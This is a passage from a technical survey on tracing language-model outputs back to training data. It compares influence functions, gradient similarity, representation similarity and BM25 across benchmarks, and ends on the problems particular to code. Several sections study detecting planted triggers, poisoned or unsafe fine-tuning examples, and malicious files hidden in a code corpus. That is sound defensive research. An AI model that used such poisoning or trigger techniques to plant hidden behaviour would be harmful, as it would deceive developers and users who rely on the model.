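The rank correlation depends on the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each subset. Here the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, ignoring signs, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Four subsets provide only weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random order would do this well one time in six. Real tests need many more subsets, and usually several models trained on each to average out the noise. That restricts the LDS to small models or short fine-tuning runs.

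Leaving out half the data changes a model much more than leaving out one example, so training noise affects the LDS less than it affects single-example retraining. A high LDS shows that the sum of a method's attribution scores predicts how a change to the data would change the output. But the LDS compares only ranks, so a method can get the size of every effect wrong and still have an LDS of 1. Adding up attribution scores also ignores interactions between examples, such as duplicates.

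A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the top ten examples are right, either. Gao and colleagues hid 20 malicious files among 80,000. Nearly every random half of that data would contain between 5 and 15 of them. If five are enough to produce the insecure behaviour, nearly all the models retrained on those halves will show it, and the LDS will be weak evidence of whether a method can find the malicious files.

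The usual LDS also uses only average outputs, so it would miss an example that mainly makes training less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the full distributions of outputs instead, which takes almost no extra computation because the retrained models already exist.

### Planted examples and corrupted labels

Planting examples avoids most of the retraining. Researchers add examples that teach something the rest of the data doesn't, train one model, and check how many of the planted examples a method ranks near the top when the model shows the planted behaviour. Li and colleagues tested their representation gradients this way. Fact tracing is a similar test in which the method should find passages that state a fact, although the model may also have learned that fact from other passages.

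A planted test can be too easy if it covers only the planted behaviour. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an image generator trained on 5,000 photographs of planes and 200 handwritten zeros. A version of TracIn correctly traced generated images of zeros to the training zeros. For images of planes, however, it often returned the zeros because they were outliers with large gradients, and it did worse than random guessing. A corrected version traced both kinds of image successfully, so a test using only images of zeros would not have distinguished the two versions.

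Passing the test also doesn't show that a method measures influence, since a similarity search may pass too. The test is more informative when some of the other examples, such as a safe customer lookup, look like the planted ones but teach the opposite.

Detecting corrupted labels is an older test, used mostly with classifiers. Researchers take a labelled dataset, such as emails marked as spam or not, and deliberately change some of the labels. To find the mislabelled emails, they then rank all the emails, often by self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. Training on the other emails favours the correct label, so the model may predict a wrong one only because it trained on that email. Removing the email from training would then sharply raise the loss on it, so its self-influence is high.

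Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are mislabelled. Checking 200 at random would find about 20 of the errors, so a ranking that puts 80 of them in its first 200 would save a lot of work. Wrong labels are common because many datasets, as Zhu and Cangelosi note, come from the web and get their labels from simple rules or from workers without expertise. But real mistakes tend to involve ambiguous cases and may be harder to find than labels changed at random.

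This test shows that a method can find examples that conflict with the rest of the data. It gives little evidence of whether the method can trace an output, because self-influence doesn't involve a query. Nguyen and colleagues describe the retrieval of mislabelled or poisoned examples as an indirect measure of an attribution method.

### Comparing methods with each other

Researchers can also compare the rankings of different methods, which requires no retraining. Agreement doesn't prove that two methods are right, since they may share a flaw, but strong disagreement means that at least one of them measures influence poorly. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between gradient and embedding rankings. The two embedding models ranked documents similarly, but the gradient methods agreed less than expected for methods with a shared basis.

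Plain gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible rank correlation on average, yet the scores of one could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Both results can hold because the prediction test also counts a reversed ranking as a success. The two rankings may be positively correlated for some queries and negatively for others, which would cancel out in the average. If so, the methods would sometimes disagree about whether a file encouraged or discouraged the insecure lookup. Schoenegger and Roth used a quick approximation of the inverse Hessian, so a more accurate one such as EK-FAC might give a different result.

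The overall pattern was similar across models and tasks, including code, so it probably isn't an accident of one experiment. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over payment for training data, for example, each side could present a ranking that favours it.

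## Which methods work best on ordinary text?

No single method is best in every comparison on ordinary text. BM25 is very good at finding passages that state a fact when they share distinctive words with the query. Gradient methods are often better at finding the examples that change the model, but their results depend heavily on how the software normalises the gradients and which loss it uses. Representation similarity comes first in some tests and last in others.

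Published results have conflicted for years. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) found that simple similarity measures matched influence functions on text classification, and Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that BM25 beat gradient methods at fact tracing. On a later benchmark, however, BM25 did worse than gradient methods. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that nobody could identify the cause because the benchmarks differed in training data, queries and tasks all at once.

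### Supporting passages and influential ones

Chang and colleagues compared the methods on their 8-billion-parameter model using 5,415 facts. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then all 365 million passages of the pretraining corpus.

They measured support by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. A fact scores 1 if that passage comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth, and the *mean reciprocal rank* is the average score over all facts. For influence, the table below gives the average rise in the answer's probability after one extra training step on a passage from the top ten. Gecko, also in the table, is a separate encoder.

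| Method | Wikipedia: support | Wikipedia: influence | Corpus: support | Corpus: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, less than the examples TrackStar chose did. Gradient methods don't automatically do well on the influence test, even though a dot product of gradients estimates the effect of the same kind of training step that the test measures. Without normalisation, the examples chosen by dot product raised the probability by only 0.04% on the full corpus. The top results were often long, irrelevant passages, whose gradients are large because they add up over many tokens.

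A method's score also depends on how many candidates it has to search. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK about 300 candidates per fact, as earlier researchers had done, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences. A good result on a small set of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a whole corpus.

Some of TrackStar's mistakes came from repetitive text. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model wrongly answered English. TrackStar's third result for this query was a web page that repeatedly stated that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that weak matches like these add up across a passage until the passage outranks better evidence.

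The TrackStar study also traced 1,592 answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information.

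### A poor result for influence functions

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, then tested whether influence functions could trace harmful answers to harmful training examples, and other answers to examples of the same class, such as the same emotion or type of sum. They also tested whether answers set off by a trigger phrase could be traced to examples containing that phrase.

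They tested the plain gradient product, LiSSA, and DataInf, a fast influence estimate for models fine-tuned with LoRA. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
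| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar changes, 10 classes | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Five triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, the gradient product was right only 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. Harmless examples most likely ranked at the top because they had large gradients, since none of the three influence estimates corrects for gradient length. For a query about insider trading, both LiSSA and the gradient product ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

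Li and colleagues offer three explanations. One is approximation error. If the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, adding a damping constant $\lambda$ to all of them makes the inverse nearly the same in every direction:

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

The influence function then reduces to a plain gradient product, which would explain why LiSSA and the gradient product gave such similar results. However, the training gradients tend to lie in the few directions that do have curvature, so correcting for curvature can still matter.

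Another explanation for the poor influence estimates is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. As training went on, the accuracy of these estimates stayed low and unstable, while representation similarity remained accurate.

Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental explanation to be that a change in parameters may not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and fine-tuning on harmful ones both moved the parameters a distance of 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 0.24 percentage points in the first case and 90.71 in the second. This isn't strong evidence against influence functions, because an influence score multiplies the movement by the query's gradient, so movements of equal length in different directions can have very different scores.

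As with planted examples, a method can pass these tests by finding similar examples rather than influential ones. Li and colleagues also trained new models on the examples each method selected. Models trained on the examples selected by representation similarity did better on emotions and grammar, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. These results show which examples are useful for teaching a task, but not which ones caused a particular answer.

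### DATE-LM: different winners for different tasks

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark from three practical uses of attribution, and no method won them all.

These methods can be used to choose training data. In one experiment, a partly trained model with a billion parameters was trained further on data selected by each method, and its results were averaged over seven standard tests. At the later of two starting points, random selection scored 49.83. BM25 and gradient cosine both scored 50.26, although gradient cosine took 11 times as much computation. The best score, 50.63, came from a classifier that rates how educational a page is and doesn't measure influence.

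The second use is finding unsafe examples. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 of them into 10,000 ordinary conversations, then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. The scores below measure how well each method ranked the unsafe examples above the rest, and a perfect score is 1. The attribution methods used Llama-3.1-8B, while WildGuard is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

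| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Every attribution method did much worse when the look-alikes were present, while WildGuard was almost unaffected. Methods that use cosine similarity did better than those that use dot products, which supports the idea that large gradients made the influence estimates worse in Li and colleagues' tests.

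The third use is fact tracing. To stop BM25 from succeeding on shared words alone, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 results then contained 31% of the supporting texts for BM25, 63% for gradient cosine, 63% for representation similarity and 23% for the gradient dot product. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the simple baselines on this task.

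### A benchmark of invented facts

Yu and colleagues designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out why attribution methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on made-up facts, so it could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it.

In the first task, each fact is about an invented function that always returns the same value. For example, `f2` returns `v2` for any input number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents about each function in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated tests. The query uses the phrase "The output of f2(67)". None of these documents contains that phrase or uses 67 as an example.

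The second task uses invented sorting rules. Under one rule, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The query is about a "valise", a word that doesn't appear in the training documents, and the item has a new combination of properties.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50. For the function task, they also built versions with *lexical distractors*, one for each real document. A distractor copies the query's wording and ends with the right answer but is about a different function, so it provides no evidence for the fact.

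They measure recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that rank in the top $N$. The table gives recall for the function task with 50 facts and no distractors, where a random ranking would score 0.02.

| Method | $N=1$ | $N=10$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
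| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's decline came from its projection, which compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers per gradient, TRAK's recall fell from 0.97 to 0.51.

Besides redundancy, the decline could also come from fewer passes over each document. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model went through each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. The experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

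Distractors lowered recall even more. TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero for every $N$, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because the function's unique name appears in both the query and the correct documents. On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32, while BM25 scored 1.

Changing the number of facts usually mattered less. The one large exception was with ten documents per fact, where EK-FAC's recall dropped from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

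Li and colleagues' argument about approximation error applies to heavily damped estimates rather than to influence functions in general. Both studies used LoRA, but this one used almost no damping for EK-FAC, whose average recall was 0.59, compared with 0.07 for the gradient dot product. The inverse Hessian can therefore make a large difference in a LoRA model.

### Why cross-entropy mutes confident tokens

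The gradient methods did badly even though the right documents plainly state the answer. Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to *cross-entropy*, the loss that language models minimise in training.

Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct token. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

The alternative is the *negative log-odds*, which compares $p$ with the probability of all the other tokens together:

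$$\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big) = -\Big(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\Big)\nabla_\theta p = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

The two gradients point the same way and differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

As the probability $p$ that the model gives the correct token approaches 1, the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. The log-odds gradient doesn't shrink in this way. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each possible token, and raising the correct token's score lowers cross-entropy at a rate of $1-p$ but always lowers the negative log-odds at a rate of 1.

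Suppose a document says that `f2` returns `v2`, and that after many passes the model predicts `v2` with probability 0.999. The token that states the fact then keeps only 0.1% of its log-odds gradient. An unimportant word that the model predicts with probability 0.2 keeps 80%, a share 800 times as large.

TRAK includes the factor $1-p$ on purpose, as part of its leave-one-out formula. However, a token's gradient may be small at the end of training because the model has learned the fact from that token. Dropping the factor restores the token's score, but the original derivation no longer supports the formula, so the change has to be justified by its results.

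TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus its average token probability. The model had memorised the real documents, so this factor was below 0.01 for them, but it was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. As a result, TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

### How irrelevant tokens dilute the evidence

A document's gradient is an average over its tokens, so its attribution score is an average of token scores. If only a few tokens state the fact being traced, noise from the other tokens can hide their scores.

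Suppose a document has 240 tokens, four of which state the answer and score 5 each. The other 236 have random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The four answer tokens add 20 to the document's total, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 15. A document of the same length without the answer would outrank this one about 18% of the time, so in a set of 2,500 such documents, roughly 440 would rank above it. If we instead score each document by the average of its four highest token scores, the document with the answer scores about 5, while one without it typically scores about 2.4.

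Yu and colleagues therefore changed existing methods by replacing cross-entropy with the negative log-odds for each token of the training document, and by averaging only the ten highest token scores. The table gives the recall, averaged over the numbers of documents per fact.

| Task and method | Original score | Top 10 tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions: dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
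| Functions: EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions: TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| With distractors: dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors: EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| With distractors: TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Sorting rules: dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules: EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Sorting rules: TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

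Across all the tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the gradient dot product, with gains for four other methods in between. With cross-entropy as the loss, selecting the top tokens did little for any method except EK-FAC, presumably because the signal from the tokens that state the answer was too weak for them to reach the top ten. With log-odds on the function task, answer tokens appeared in the top ten 5 to 11 times as often as their share of the document would predict.

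Part of the improvement with distractors comes from document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging over all tokens gives each useful token in a distractor far more weight than one in a real document. When Yu and colleagues kept the log-odds loss but summed the token scores instead of averaging them, the dot product's recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 without selecting tokens. In a corpus with very long documents, summing could favour those documents too much, as the long, irrelevant passages in Chang and colleagues' search suggest.

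TrackStar still failed with distractors, probably because it divides by the length of the whole document's gradient, and selecting tokens doesn't undo that. The benchmark's version also lacked two of the original method's corrections.

Chang and colleagues found that ordinary loss gradients worked better than the alternatives they tried, including the log-odds-style function used in TRAK. They think this is partly because TRAK applies its correction once per document instead of once per token, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. But nobody has yet shown that the log-odds-style function works on a full pretraining corpus.

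### The retraining check

Yu and colleagues also tested the same changes on real text, because high recall on invented facts doesn't prove that they help there. They used the benchmark Akyürek and colleagues had built from Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for those facts and retrained the model with eight random seeds. Models retrained on all the data got 86% of the 50 facts right on average. The table shows how many percentage points that accuracy fell after each removal.

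| Ranking used | Share of supporting examples removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top 10 tokens | 28% | 46 |
| Dot product, original | 8% | 7 |
| Dot product, log-odds and top 10 tokens | 18% | 23 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |

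Changing the loss helped all three gradient methods. It helped TRAK the most, increasing its effect by a factor of 4.9. Selecting the top tokens made little further difference, perhaps because the evidence in these short examples is less concentrated.

The last two rows are more surprising. Removing every example labelled as stating the facts lowered the score by only 9 points. Removing the examples picked by EK-FAC's best ranking lowered it by 46, even though they included barely a quarter of the fact-stating examples. This is stronger evidence for the gap between support and influence than Chang and colleagues' single training step, because it comes from models retrained without the examples.

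The model learned a pattern of answers, rather than a single fact, from some of the influential examples. Removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same type, but by no more than 4 points on unrelated facts. A developer who deleted these examples to correct one false answer could therefore make the model less accurate on many related facts.

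### Why representation similarity wins and then fails

Representation similarity was nearly perfect in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but in CATT it averaged 0.10 on the functions, 0.14 on the sorting rules and zero with distractors. The main difference between the tests is whether the examples that resemble the query are reliably the right ones.

In Li and colleagues' tests, a query about a crime had the same form as the harmful training examples, while the other examples were ordinary requests about subjects such as recycling. In CATT, the right documents look nothing like the query, and the distractors are almost word-for-word copies of it. When Yu and colleagues compared each real document with the distractors for the same query, representation similarity scored the distractors higher almost every time.

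DATE-LM supports this explanation because it changed the data but kept the model and method the same. Adding safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones lowered representation similarity's score from 0.989 to 0.585.

Yu and colleagues conclude that final representations alone lack useful signals for attribution, but they tested only the activation at the last token. That activation reflects the point just before the answer in a query, whereas in a training document it may reflect the end of a table or a summary. Averaging activations over the whole document, or subtracting the activation for a contrasting answer as Xiao and Aranguri did, might work better.

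### From benchmarks to real corpora

Yu and colleagues list several limits of their benchmark, CATT. Every answer is a single token, so CATT doesn't test whether a method can trace a long response. Each model learns only one task. The number of top tokens to keep is a new setting, and outside a benchmark there are no known answers to tune it against. BM25's near-perfect scores show that shared words remain an easy shortcut, so Yu and colleagues call for datasets without that shortcut.

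The fine-tuned models were also unusual. The three that Yu and colleagues checked scored 16 to 30 percentage points lower than the original Qwen3.5-4B on a broad test of knowledge. Developers would not normally accept such a loss. The heavy memorisation that caused it may make the factor $1-p$ seem more harmful than it normally is.

Running time also limits the use of the better scores. Computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 short documents and 200 queries, including the separate token scores, took 39 hours on one GPU. BM25 took a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

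The *Capability Provenance* study (2026) found the scores of single documents too noisy, so it aggregated them. If the noise in each score is independent, adding up 100 scores multiplies the noise by only ten, while any effect the documents share grows a hundredfold. The total can show which kind of data taught the model something, but not which individual document did.

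## What makes code different from prose for these methods?

Most tests of attribution on language models have used prose, but the company with the insecure lookup is asking about code. In *Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed an auditing system for such questions. When an evaluation found a flaw, the system would look for the training examples behind it using influence functions, gradient analysis, similarity search and an analysis of the model's attention. A language model would weigh the results, and the system would then turn the pattern into a rule that a code scanner could use to search the rest of the corpus. Wang and colleagues reported no experiments, and they listed the performance of single-example methods on code, which "remains untested", among the open challenges.

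Older studies of code document heavy duplication, freely chosen names, predictable syntax, changes confined to a few lines, and behaviour that a computer can test. Claims about how these properties affect an attribution method are mostly hypotheses derived from how the method works. More recent experiments have covered parts of this question (from "Can these methods find wrongly labelled examples in code datasets?" onwards).

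### Clone types and a worked example

Programmers often copy code and adapt it, and software engineers call the result a *code clone*. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, give the usual four types:

- *Type-1* clones are identical except for comments and layout.
- *Type-2* clones may also differ in their names and in literal values, such as numbers and strings.
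- *Type-3* clones may also have statements that someone added, changed or removed.
- *Type-4* clones look different but do the same job.

Suppose a code assistant writes `def mean(xs): return sum(xs)/len(xs)`, and someone wants to find training functions that do the same. The training set contains three candidates:

```python
# A
def average(values): return sum(values)/len(values)

# B
def mean(xs): return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]

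# C
def avg(a):
    t = 0
    for v in a:
        t += v
    return t/len(a)
```

A is a Type-2 clone of the query, and C is a Type-4 clone. B has the right name but sorts the list and returns the middle value, which is the median if the list has an odd length. The table compares the words in each function with those in the query, ignoring numbers and punctuation. The overlap is the number of words the two functions share divided by the number that appear in either.

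| Function | Words in both | Words in either | Overlap | Result for [1, 2, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | 4 |

The query returns 4, so word overlap ranks the only wrong function first. BM25 would probably favour B even more, because B shares the fairly uncommon words `mean` and `xs` with the query, while most of the words A shares with it occur in a great many Python files.

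Replacing the names programmers chose with neutral ones, numbered in order of appearance, solves half of the problem. A becomes identical to the query and scores 1. C rises to 0.50 but still ranks below B, which stays at 0.71.

A gradient method could do better. B and the query are identical up to `return`, after which B has `sorted` and the query has `sum`. Training on B makes `sorted` more likely at that point and `sum` less likely, so B should get a negative score if the query's loss covers only the body of the function. If the loss also covers the opening `def mean(xs)`, B's identical opening would raise its score and might make it positive. This is a hypothesis about a toy case, but it suggests that which query tokens the loss covers could decide whether B looks helpful or harmful.

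Real datasets rarely separate the types so cleanly. BigCloneBench, a widely used Java dataset, has about 8.5 million Type-4 pairs and only 162,000 pairs of the other three types. *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) leaves the Type-4 pairs out of its tests because too many aren't true clones. Han and colleagues found that the pairs in BigCloneBench also tend to look alike. When they averaged each function's word embeddings, clones had a mean cosine similarity of 0.866. A method can therefore do well on this dataset without recognising what a function computes.

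### Duplication

Public code contains many duplicate files. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenCoder* that nearly 75% of the files they collected from GitHub for a training corpus were exact duplicates. Removing near-duplicates as well cut the volume of files by another 6%. Allamanis (2018) examined ten research datasets in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*. Their creators had already tried to remove exact copies, but the share of files that were near-duplicates still ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%.

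Some newer corpora also include the past versions of each file. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured 306 public repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. When a file changes, about nine in ten of the tokens in the new version were already there. Exact deduplication removes almost none of this repetition, because every version differs slightly from the last. A standard tool for removing near-duplicates reduces the history to about two copies. Chopra cites earlier work which found that about 7% of tokens in C4, a large collection of web text, lay inside repeated passages of 50 tokens. The two measures differ, so the comparison with code is rough.

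Allamanis points out that a file with $c$ copies has $c$ times the weight in the training loss. The model therefore learns the file's content more strongly, while each copy matters less. Suppose that 40 near-copies of the web-shop helper and 10 safe files are the only training files that look up a customer. Let the model simply count them, and write the insecure version with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{k+s+2}$$

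where $k$ is the number of insecure files and $s$ is the number of safe ones. (Adding 1 to each count avoids probabilities of zero.)

| Helpers removed | Probability of the insecure version | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41/52 = 0.79 | – |
| 1 | 40/51 = 0.78 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 1/12 = 0.08 | 2.25 |

The leave-one-out effects of the 40 helpers add up to 0.21, less than a tenth of their joint effect. A real network doesn't work by counting like this, but leave-one-out effects should still understate the joint effect whenever the remaining copies can substitute for the one removed.

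Influence functions should reproduce part of the split. Each copy of the helper adds curvature to the training loss in the direction of the helper's gradient. If the rest of the corpus contributes a curvature of 1 in that direction and each copy adds 0.1, the total is 1.1 with one copy and 5 with 40. Each of the 40 then scores only 22% as much as a single copy would, even with the same gradient. Grad-Dot ignores curvature, so this effect wouldn't lower its scores. Scores from both methods would fall if the model had seen the helper so often that it predicted the text almost perfectly.

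Cosine methods and similarity search should give all near-copies of a relevant file high and nearly equal scores, so the copies could fill the top ranks and crowd out other examples. Grouping near-copies and scoring each group as a single training example might help every family of methods. A retraining test would then have to delete the whole group at once. The results would depend on how similar two files must be to share a group.

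Deduplication also makes it harder to establish where code came from. From each set of copies, Huang and colleagues kept the file with the most stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and the latest commit, which may not be the original. They also deleted the copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of files. So even a perfect attribution method could identify a popular copy with no author's name on it.

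### Freely chosen names

A programmer can rename a variable without changing what the program does, and different people choose different names. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) estimates the chance that two developers would pick the same name. The researchers asked many people to name a variable, then squared the share of people who chose each name and added up the squares. The median was 6.9%, according to a follow-up, *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021), which itself found 4.9%. A replication, *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), found 6.0%. People agree much more on some variables. In the follow-up, 17 of 40 people chose the same name for a variable holding an elevator's current location.

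This should hurt word matching when a model has learned a technique and writes it with new names, as with function A, but help when the model reproduces someone's code. If three names each had an independent 6% chance of matching, all three would match by chance about once in 4,600 cases. Common names such as `name` or `i` would match far more often, so matches on unusual names are the useful evidence.

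Code has many unusual names. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) counted the distinct tokens in collections of about 17 million tokens each and found 241,138 in English, 283,255 in Java and 862,575 in Ruby. The code figures are somewhat inflated because each quoted string counts as one token. But programmers also keep inventing names for new files, whereas English needs fewer new words as a collection grows. BM25 gives rarer names more weight. In a corpus of 80,000 files, a name that occurs in three has a weight of 10.0, compared with 7.6 for `customers` in the earlier example.

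Encoders can match functions that use different names, though many still rely on names. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five encoders on C and C++ functions, using English descriptions as queries. They replaced the names in the code with neutral placeholders such as `var_b`, or with random names. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for functions that use programmer-defined types.

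| Encoder | Original names | Neutral names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Nomic-emb-code | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| OASIS | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Scores fell less for functions that use only standard types and functions. On these, random names lowered Voyage-code-3's score from 0.87 to 0.81.

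Venuta and colleagues used code as the query, which is closer to tracing a generated function. They describe the best encoders as robust to renaming. But when they removed the comments from Java code, precision for one of these encoders, CodeXEmbed, fell from 87% to 72%, so even a strong encoder can depend on text that doesn't affect the program.

In the same study, every encoder reached 98% precision on Type-2 clones. On Type-3 clones, precision ranged from 29% to 70%, and most of the best encoders did worse than older, smaller ones. Venuta and colleagues suggest that the strong encoders ignore the small differences in wording that help identify a Type-3 clone. The scoring may also be partly responsible, because a result counted as correct only if the dataset labelled the pair as Type-3. An encoder could therefore lose points for finding another function that did the same job.

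Representation similarity has a related weakness. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which syntax and names were easier to recover from a model's activations than whether two programs were equivalent. Misleading names often harmed code search and clone detection more than random names. Function B has a misleading name, so representation similarity might well rank it above C, although these experiments didn't test attribution.

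Gradient methods may also give names too much weight. The model has to predict a name when it first appears, and an unexpected name produces a large gradient. If the query's loss covers the whole insecure lookup, the result may partly reflect which files led the model to call a variable `name`. Computing the loss only on the tokens that join the strings should reduce this effect.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) uses renaming to distinguish a model's reliance on names from its reliance on the program's behaviour. The earlier suggestion to rename the lookup's variables and check whether the top-ranked files change applies the same idea to attribution.

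### Predictable syntax

Code is easier to predict than prose. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java has about 3 to 4 bits less entropy per token than English, which means a language model typically assigns the right token 8 to 16 times as much probability in Java as in English. This is partly because a programming language has a small, fixed set of keywords and punctuation marks. But Java was still more repetitive than English after Casalnuovo and colleagues accounted for syntax, which suggests that programmers also choose to write in familiar ways. These results come from older kinds of language model, and current ones presumably predict code even better.

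Predictability affects gradient methods because cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.99 and the operator after it with probability 0.5. The multipliers are then 0.01 and 0.5, so if the two log-odds gradients are equally long, the operator's loss gradient is 50 times as long as the bracket's.

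Cross-entropy gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, which seems useful for code. In `sum(xs)/len(xs)`, the division sign helps make the function a mean, while the closing brackets only match the opening ones. With cross-entropy, four brackets predicted at 0.99 have a combined weight of 0.04, compared with 0.5 for an operator predicted at 0.5. With log-odds, the brackets would have a combined weight of 4, compared with 1 for the operator. Switching to log-odds helped a lot on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, but it might therefore add noise on code. They changed the loss only for the training documents, so the query's own brackets would keep their low weight, which would limit the noise.

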